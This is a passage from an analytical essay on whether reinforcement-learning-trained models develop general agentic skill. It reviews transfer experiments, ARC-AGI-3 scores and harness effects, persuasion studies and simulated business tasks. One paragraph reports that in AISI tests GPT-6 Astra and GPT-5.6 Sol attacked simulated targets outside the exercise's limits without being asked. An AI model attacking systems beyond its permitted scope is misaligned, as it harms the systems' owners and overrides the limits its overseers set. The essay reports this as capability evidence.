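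Greenblatt broadly accepts this point, but notes that his estimate doesn't allow unlimited labour. He adds that an agent that can do a week of connected work could still accomplish a great deal if other agents could continue from its notes. Both explanations may be partly right. The difference matters for the narrow-improvement scenario because a year-long project made of small, separately tested repairs is much weaker evidence of general agentic skill than a year spent pursuing a plan that produces results only at the end.

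Greenblatt's other tests support the same conclusion. When he asked agents to improve an AI system that experts had already optimised, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. He says they lack taste, the ability to make good choices when the right one isn't obvious. He thinks taste comes mostly from pretraining or RL in the same field, transfers poorly between fields, and is improving much more slowly than agents' ability to carry out tasks.

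Agents can do far better when improvement is easy to measure. In one Anthropic test, Claude has made code that trains an AI model run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. That estimate doesn't cover what the person could achieve with another week, so we can't conclude that Claude is thirteen times as good as an expert. But on this task, Claude can get a result that would take a skilled person well over a working day, if they could reach it at all.

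### Cybersecurity and persuasion

Computer security also gives an attacker clear feedback, because an attempt to enter a system either works or fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks. In September 2026 it reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, completed an attack on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

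Nobody had asked the models to carry out this attack, and the targets were outside the limits of the exercise. The figures therefore reflect both a model's ability to attack and its inclination to do so. A model that stayed within the limits would have scored zero, however skilled it was. The figures are good evidence that models can complete serious attacks without step-by-step help, but because they include no human comparison, they don't show that models are better than the best human attackers.

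The evidence on persuasion does include comparisons with experts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and some of its researchers came from AISI, whose work is testing AI systems. But the donations make the result hard to dismiss as a matter of style, because people had to act on what they had heard.

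Models have beaten professionals at persuasion, even though no program can verify that an argument will change someone's mind, and an argument that works on one person may fail on another. This suggests that models can become superhuman at tasks where a program can't verify the answer.

Models may reach expert level where someone can measure the outcome quickly and often, even if no one can verify the answer itself. In persuasion, researchers can't verify an argument, but they can count donations, and a conversation is short enough to repeat with thousands of people. That pattern would not prove that measurement caused the skill, because models already see an enormous number of arguments in pretraining and can recall relevant facts faster than a canvasser can. Persuading a stranger in one conversation is also a much smaller task than winning an election, where a campaign must choose whom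 to persuade, keep its promises consistent and respond to an opponent for months.

### Quality, speed and volume

In most of these fields, failed attempts do little harm. If a model proves a theorem once in 100 attempts, the kernel can identify the valid proof, and mathematicians will judge the model by that one. An accountant with the same record would be useless, because nobody could tell which set of accounts to trust. Luna's employer could not discard the days when the shop had no staff. High scores on tasks that reward the best attempt are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do jobs where every attempt must be adequate.

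Persuasion is again an exception. A canvasser can't discard the conversations that fail, so the AI systems must have done well across many conversations. But the conversations were separate, so a mistake in one did not make the next one harder, whereas a bad hire in a business can still cause problems a month later.

The models' advantage in Greenblatt's software projects was mostly speed and cost. Good engineers with enough time would have written cleaner code, and probably a better program. The models' work was therefore not superhuman by the definition used here, even though a company might reasonably prefer a rough program now to a good one in several years.

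Volume is harder to separate from quality in mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off. The model achieved something no expert had, but perhaps by doing a larger amount of difficult work than one person could, rather than by having a deeper idea.

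The same may be true of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis that OpenAI's model proved in October. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but not managed to put together. His first impression was that Alpöge and Claude's proof is different. Until mathematicians can explain that proof, they won't know whether it contains a new idea or combines more old ones than a person could keep track of.

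## Does skill trained in one domain carry over to others?

Superhuman mathematics fits the narrow-improvement scenario only if the skill stays largely within mathematics. Transfer is improvement on kinds of tasks that were not in the training. If transfer is strong, a laboratory that trained a model on many narrow tasks would end up with a general agent, whether or not it was aiming for one. If transfer is weak, the model would have many separate skills, and learning to prove a famous conjecture would not make it better at running Luna's shop.

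The amount of transfer measured in an experiment depends on how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, contrast moving from one shopping site to another with moving from shopping to mathematics. They note that much of the published evidence that RL generalises concerns transfer between similar tasks. General agentic skill requires transfer between domains as different as shopping and mathematics.

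### From mathematics to code, law and conversation

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 18 open RL-trained models with the model it started from, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points in the others.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Outside their training domains, 12 of the 18 models got worse, but the changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. The three models in one programming family, from smallest to largest, changed by +2.6, −23.3 and +24.3 points outside programming. Eight of the 18 models also got worse in the domain they had trained on, so the sample includes RL training that failed.

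Some of the low scores may reflect badly formatted answers rather than a lack of knowledge. On a medical test with three possible answers per question, training on finance lowered a model's score from 3.3% to 1.3%. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model was probably failing to put its answers in the required form both before and after the training.

Hu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points on everything else combined. It improved at programming, so the loss came from fields such as law and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions. They attribute this to the variety of such questions, since practice at reading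 a contract may not help with making a diagnosis.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere after the same mathematics training. The 1.4-point gain is small but statistically significant, so even this study doesn't show that transfer is always absent.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied more domains and larger models in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable examples in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation tasks, the model has to work out what a program does without running it. To test transfer, they drew 3,000 examples from each domain and trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved when the models trained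 on other domains, but logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the models trained on them directly.

The researchers think this is because pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL can bring those skills out. They did not measure how much of each domain the models had seen, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, much of the apparent transfer is training in one domain bringing out what the model had already learned about another in pretraining. Such training would then improve general agentic skill only if the model had learned that in pretraining too. The same issue arises in the dispute over whether RL adds ability.

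Transfer was also weakest on the hardest tests. Training on other domains helped with ordinary school and competition mathematics but much less with AIME, a harder competition, and hardly at all with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. A laboratory that wants a model to perform at expert level in a field will therefore probably have to train it in that field. Doing so may even lower its performance in other fields. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixed set, it scored higher on AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on simple programming tasks (73.1% versus 82.3%). It scored slightly higher on one difficult test of reading tables.

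From each training run, the researchers kept the version of the model with the best average score across all domains. If anything, this made transfer look better, because it favoured versions that had not lost their other skills.

Mathematics and conversation are further apart. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) independently varied the training prompts and the way answers earn a reward, which usually change together. They trained a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts from either mathematics or open-ended conversation. The reward came either from a check against the correct answer or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

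| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with answer checking | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation, without an answer key, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also raised the conversation score, but only to about half of what training on conversation achieved. Another model, trained with answer checking on 46 times as many prompts, scored about the same in conversation, at 30.3%, so more training of this kind did not close the gap.

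These results look more hopeful than those of Hu and colleagues, perhaps because Yin and colleagues began with a model fresh from pretraining. It had yet to learn habits that help in almost every domain, such as reasoning in steps and finishing an answer. Most of the gain in mathematics and code was in place after only 1,000 prompts, as one would expect if training were establishing such habits. The reasoning improved as well as the presentation, with the share of mathematics answers containing faulty reasoning falling from 26.6% to about 20%.

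The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's written solutions, so it had fewer general habits left to gain. Only the Llama model, which had not been through that stage, improved outside mathematics. This is a single comparison between two different models, but Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between trained and untrained domains widened during training before levelling off. If the general benefits come early, the very large amounts of RL that laboratories now do will mostly improve skill in the domains they train on.

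### From one interactive world to another

Transfer between sets of questions may be a poor guide to transfer between agent tasks, because an agent has to act and respond to what happens. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, an online shop; SearchQA, which requires finding answers with a search engine; TextCraft, a game of making objects from ingredients; ALFWorld, a household described in text; and BabyAI, a simple grid of rooms. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's change in score, in percentage points.

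| Trained in | Change in the same world | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Skill carried over well within a single environment, but much less to other environments. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the model's score on its hard tasks from 17.4% to 77.5%. In environments where the model hadn't trained, its score rose by an average of 3.4 points, about a twelfth of the gain in the environment where it had. For the smaller model, the fraction was about a fifteenth.

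The model trained with a search engine improved from 28.6% to 47.1% in the online shop, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. The model trained in BabyAI fell from 28.6% to 10.3% in the same shop. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and the researchers found that the model had come to depend on the list. In both cases the model carried over a particular habit, and whether it helped or hurt depended on whether the new environment resembled the old one.

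Some errors also became more common in unfamiliar worlds. Xi and colleagues had a language model classify agents' failures in WebShop. Agents trained there lost track of the situation in 4.3% of their failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In every world, more than a tenth of failures came from agents that stuck to a mistaken belief without checking it. These errors are failures of modelling and error correction, which are parts of general agentic skill.

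Liu and colleagues got worse results from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Training it in WebShop cut its success rate in the ALFWorld household from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training it in ALFWorld cut its success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. The model had needed brief practice in WebShop to reach 34.4%, so forgetting what it had just learned may partly explain the drop in WebShop, but not the drop in ALFWorld.

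The choice of training world mattered, but realism did not seem to help. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other skills better than training in the realistic household did. Liu and colleagues suggest that good training worlds require long plans and give the agent a lot of information to sift. Comparing four worlds is not enough to establish this, so they tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions the agent read. After WebShop training with these details, the model scored 17.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 10.8% without them. This was still below the 25.8% it had scored before training, so the added details reduced the loss of skill but did not produce positive transfer.

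### Does training in more worlds produce more transfer?

Laboratories would train an agent in more than one world, so even weak transfer from each could add up to a general agent. If each world gave a twelfth of the benefit of training directly in the world where the agent will be used, and these benefits simply added up, then training in twelve worlds would be as good as direct training. The benefits would not add up this way if the agent mostly learned in each new world what it had already learned in earlier ones.

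Skill carries over better when models train in more worlds. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on growing collections of automatically checked reasoning tasks and tested them on 50 held-out kinds of task. All four models did better as the collection grew. More practice on the same kinds of task was not enough, even though each kind could generate unlimited problems. *Agent World Model* (2026) found that training in 10 simulated worlds severely damaged performance, while training in 100 helped and 526 helped further. The single-world experiments may therefore understate how well RL works at the scale laboratories use.

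*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) gives the theoretical reason. Training in a single world rewards whatever gets the best results there, including habits that work nowhere else. Training across many worlds rewards the best average result, so habits that depend on one world's peculiarities no longer help. The agent also gets practice dealing with new rules.

The largest experiment of this sort comes from Renmin University and ByteDance. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in up to 1,978 worlds, each with its own database and tools. The model's average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500 worlds.

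But half of that average gain came from a single web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Imitation may also account for some of the improvement, because the models first imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, and the starting score of 18.4% was measured before that training. The gains were also smaller on tests less like the training tasks. On Claw-Eval, which covers a broader range of assistant work, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 25.6% to 30.5%.

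He, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how fast the benefit grows. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of worlds, tasks and attempts separately. They define the loss *L* as the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it falls to zero as the success rate approaches 100%. They then fit

*L* = *L*∞ + *K* × *D*^(−α)

where *D* is the amount of whatever the laboratory increases, *K* is a constant, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however far *D* grew. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest disappears. For new worlds, meaning different code repositories, applications or websites, α was about 0.44. It was about 0.26 for new tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same task. Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the removable loss (1 − 2^(−0.44)), compared with 16% for doubling the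 tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts.

In one comparison, training a model on eight code repositories instead of one, with the same total amount of training, raised its success rate on repositories it had never seen from 18.0% to 26.1%. Because the amount of training was the same, this gain in transfer came from the greater variety of repositories.

By the same formula, halving the removable loss takes nearly five times as many worlds, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 190 times as many. These larger numbers are extrapolations, because the main comparisons covered no more than eight worlds in each domain. The test worlds were also always of the same general kind as the training worlds. An agent trained on code repositories was tested on an unfamiliar repository, but never on a different kind of work.

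*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such experiments, concludes that the gains from adding more training worlds quickly run out unless the worlds differ from one another. It also describes a study in which the best single strategy fell further behind strategies adapted to each world as the worlds became more varied. An agent that trains on a wide enough range of worlds will eventually need to work out which strategy suits a new situation, which is close to the definition of general agentic skill. None of these experiments shows a model developing that skill.

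Varied training problems can help even within a narrow subject. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming contest problems. The four kinds required different reasoning about programs, such as predicting an output or working back to an input.

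### Do larger models transfer more?

Larger models might be better at finding what different tasks have in common. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that the strategies small models learn work poorly in unfamiliar environments, and attributes this to the models' weaker starting abilities. A study by He and colleagues found that gains from training variety rose slightly more steeply in larger models. In mathematics and code, the exponent for these gains was 0.38 at 4 billion parameters and 0.43 at 14 billion, but the margins of error overlap.

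Other experiments found no trend with model size. Xi and colleagues' two models gained almost the same amount in unfamiliar worlds, 3.3 and 3.4 points. In the GURU experiments, the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern of transfer. Hu and colleagues concluded that larger models gained more in their training domains without a matching gain elsewhere, though that evidence is erratic, as the programming family described above shows. Over this range, any effect of size is too small to make up for weak transfer. But the range is narrow, and its largest models are much smaller than those that laboratories sell.

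### Why are models that are good at one thing usually good at others?

People who use these models may find all this surprising, because a better model usually seems better at almost everything. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index depends on this pattern. It gives each model a single capability number, and each test a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

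Epoch puts model capability and test difficulty on one scale, where a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, but it works only to the extent that a single number predicts a model's scores across subjects.

Dong and colleagues collected scores for nine general-purpose models on three tests of tool use. The correlation between any two tests is about 0.9, and a single factor accounts for roughly 93% of the variation. Much of this reflects the gap between weak and strong models, and the pattern disappears among the four strongest. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on one test (73.2% to 62.9%) but lower on another (33.3% to 53.1%).

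Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar mixture on a larger scale in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). One general factor dominated the scores. A second factor distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

A general factor in models' scores could mean that progress in one skill produces progress in the others. It could also arise without any transfer. Suppose mathematics and shopping have nothing in common, and each laboratory divides its training equally between them. Laboratories with more money will train models that are better at both, so the scores will correlate. Commercial laboratories do train on many things at once, because they want to sell models that can do many things.

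Comparing specialised models with broadly trained ones can help tell these explanations apart. Cheng and colleagues compared models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the AIME mathematics test, while their own model, trained on all six domains, scored 34.9%. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the specialist scored 0.5% and the broadly trained model scored 45.2%. So the general factor is good evidence that today's models improve broadly, but weak evidence that they would if laboratories trained them narrowly.

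### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks weak transfer is the central problem. In November 2025 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He argued that models are like the first student, only more so, because laboratories train them on every contest problem they can find, plus more that they generate.

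The comparison could explain why a model can win contests yet fix one bug by introducing another. But the second student also learned from years of school and ordinary life before his 100 hours of practice, and pretraining might play the same role for a model. Sutskever answers that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining, and knows far less than a model, but understands what they know more deeply.

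Evolution might also have given people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

The story also assumes part of its conclusion, because anyone who does very well after 100 hours is unusually talented, and talent may explain the better career. It doesn't show that the other student's 10,000 hours harmed him or taught him nothing he could use elsewhere. To find out, we would need to compare similar students who practised for different lengths of time.

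People don't transfer narrow practice especially well either. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed experiments with chess, music and memory training and found little sign that the training improved unrelated abilities. People's advantage over models may come more from learning new tasks quickly than from carrying over old skills. None of the experiments on models described here included people, for example by training them in WebShop and then testing them in ALFWorld, so the results can't show how much worse models are at transfer.

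Even if Sutskever is right, one model can practise far more subjects than any student. A laboratory could partly make up for poor transfer by training a model on almost everything, if it could build the environments.

### What small models can show about large ones

Nearly all the controlled experiments used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and many trained them on only a few thousand examples. They still show that transfer isn't automatic, since RL can produce a large gain in one domain and no gain, or a loss, in another. Measuring transfer requires knowing what was held back from training, and the researchers know this because they chose the training data.

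It is much less certain how far the numbers apply to the best commercial models. He and colleagues used results from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model, trained with four times as much computation as the largest run behind the prediction. They predicted 51.7% and measured 51.3%. The prediction is impressive, but the increase in scale was small, and they leave the largest commercial models to future work. A larger model trained in many thousands of worlds might learn something that no small model did.

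Transfer is hard to test in commercial models because their developers keep the training data secret. When a model does well in a supposedly new domain, outsiders can't tell whether it transferred a skill or had trained in that domain. A poor score is easier to interpret, since it shows that whatever training the model had was not enough. A developer could learn much more by leaving one domain out of a full-scale training run and publishing how well the model performed in it. Until one does, outsiders have to rely on tasks so new that no developer could have trained on them.

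## How well do models act in situations they were not trained for?

The best-known attempt to build such tasks is ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, shown as a grid of coloured cells. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them harder than the public ones and unlike them. The best model scored 0.50% in March 2026, and by November one had scored 100%. If the games really test general agentic skill, this rise is strong evidence against the narrow-improvement scenario.

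### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who designed the test, argued in 2019 that we should measure a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one has played ten hands and the other ten thousand. By Chollet's measure, the one who played ten is more intelligent. A laboratory can make a system skilled at almost any single game by giving it enough practice, so we can learn little from that skill alone about how the system would cope with the next game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* makes the idea measurable by defining intelligence as the rate at which a player converts information from the environment into behaviour.

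In practice, this means counting moves. Ten members of the public tried each game without preparation. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number finished. Credit falls with the square of the number of moves. Later levels carry more weight because they require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

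A model can therefore have some success and still get a very low score. If it finished only the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times as many moves as the baseline, it would score 0.5%.

The foundation often says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that it accepted a game only if at least two of the ten testers finished every level. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the others.

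The score also leaves out what a model learned before the game, because it counts only the moves made during the game. The designers tried to make this fair by using only ideas that everyone has, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words or cultural symbols. But a model that had practised on a million similar games would still look like an efficient learner.

### From 0.5% to 100%

In the spring, models usually saw what a control did but failed to work out how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as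 Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules.

Success on one level could make a model do worse on the next. Opus completed the first level of another game under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The error did not matter on that level, but Opus kept the assumption in the second level and never recovered.

The scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
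|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A harness is the scaffold that connects a model to a test. The July record comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list the harness used for each model. The November scores are probably comparable with Astra's higher score, since the same list gives GPT-6's score as 99.95%.

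ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it still had to make. This was very different from the way of playing ARC Prize had seen in the spring. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they could solve the games.

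In a separate trial, the foundation let Astra write and run code. Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, added the rules of combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Evaluators can inspect this modelling and error correction. The human testers had no such tools, so the trial is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people.

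Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### How much did the harness contribute?

The two September scores come from the same model playing the same games with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW adds that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. When both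 models used that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. In July, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That is enough for at most about 42 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid, and games can take hundreds of moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

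These settings only gave the model back its own earlier thoughts, whereas a harness written for particular games can tell it how to play. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes the same distinction. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

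The higher score therefore fairly measures how well Astra explores, models and plans when it can remember what it has worked out. The lower score also depends on whether the model can judge what will be worth remembering. That judgement matters outside games, because a job that lasts for months will outgrow any context window. Luna's forgotten attendance policy is an example.

Strands Agents, which makes a scaffold, claims an even larger effect. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95%, compared with an official 30.16%. The company was promoting its own product, and such a score would mean little if it came from the public games, because the foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on those by replaying human moves.

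Models may have struggled early on partly because they had trouble reading the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games as short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than models. That fits this explanation, but the text may also have made the games harder for people, and some puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly. The success of the custom harness also shows that even Opus 4.6 could read the screen well enough to win at least one game.

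### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

Practice on similar puzzles probably explained part of the progress on the two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used static puzzles. A laboratory can ask a model to invent more puzzles, solve them, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train on those. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in the real test will be very different from one the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this had happened with the leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours that the test normally assigns to them, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

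The new games make this harder. The designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs combined. The official leaderboard also aims to exclude systems specially prepared for the test.

Still, every game has the same grid, the same few controls, fixed rules and levels that build on one another. A model trained on thousands of invented games in this format could learn to try each control once, find the piece it controls and look for shapes that match. It would have to discover the rules of each new game, but it would already have a method for doing so. In the experiments on transfer, agents trained on many code repositories did better in unfamiliar ones, possibly for the same reason.

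The other scores on ARC Prize's list show that success at static puzzles does not guarantee success at games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but they score 72.44% and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. Training must have given the strongest models a skill that reasoning about puzzles did not, through either practice on games or broader practice at acting.

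If that skill were general, we would expect it to show up elsewhere. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports mixed evidence. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was 10% to 20% ahead of its predecessor in specialised fields. But the two models had the same score on the broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Astra fell in the ranking on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. It also did worse at customer service and at reasoning across long documents. These tests depend heavily on knowledge and presentation, so they could miss an improvement in exploring. Still, a large improvement in general agentic skill should have helped at least a little with customer service.

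Live Science also reports complaints that OpenAI changed its published figures, including raising the ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft to 99.9%. The foundation's results include both scores, for different amounts of reasoning. Choosing the best of six runs makes a model look better, but the worst run here scored 96.7%, so the choice makes little difference.

The people who most doubt that models have a general ability to plan think training explains nearly all of what looks like planning. arielb1, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspects that models have improved mainly by memorising good strategies for tasks that can be practised repeatedly and by remembering instructions for longer. On a short task in a field that laboratories have neglected, arielb1 would expect Astra to be not much better than GPT-4, released in 2023. Results on ARC-AGI-3 appear to refute this, unless the laboratories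 trained their models on similar games, in which case such games are no longer a neglected field.

I think practice on similar games probably helped but cannot be the whole explanation, because Astra had to learn the rules of private games while playing them, and it did so in fewer moves than people needed. It can clearly learn a small, unfamiliar world. A new test in a different format would make it easier to judge how far beyond such worlds this ability extends, provided that laboratories had finished training the models before anyone but the test's makers had seen it.

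### Longer and messier tasks

Video games made for people last much longer than the ARC games. In 2025 Gemini finished Pokémon Blue, but its operator kept adjusting the scaffold during the game. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed by July 2026 using only images of the screen. This takes planning and memory over many hours but much less exploration, because the web has many guides to the game. As arielb1 points out, a model trained on the guides mostly has to detect when it has strayed from them.

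OpenAI also cites a run in which Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The data could have included guides to the original game, but not to the sequel. Sol played through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which supplied the controls and memory. OpenAI does not mention Codex supplying any strategy.

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can pursue one aim through hundreds of connected decisions. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The scaffold gives it notes, a searchable memory and email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who tried it, but some of its runs collapsed after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. These collapses did not coincide with the context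 window filling up, so better memory, which helped so much in the ARC games, would not have been enough to prevent them. The models tested are now old, and the real shops described earlier are a better guide to what their successors do.

Paid freelance work requires less exploration because the client states the goal, but the agent must still turn a brief into something a customer would accept. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested agents on 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Many projects needed specialised design software, so an agent could fail because it lacked suitable tools as well as because it lacked a plan. The result also predates Astra by almost a year, so it is not a reliable estimate of what agents can do now.

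More recently, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench in OpenAI's own tests, according to Live Science. The benchmark tests whether agents can complete business tasks that run across several applications. The steps in these tasks are familiar, but getting all of them right is difficult. Astra scored much higher on unfamiliar games, which suggests that discovering rules and carrying out a long routine without a mistake are separate abilities.

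The AI Village, a public experiment that began in 2025, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a broad goal. In the first month the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Their task is closer to ordinary life than any game, because they must divide the work and deal with real people. But the result is harder to interpret, because visitors could offer advice in the chat and nobody repeated the month without them.

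### Learning over twelve hours

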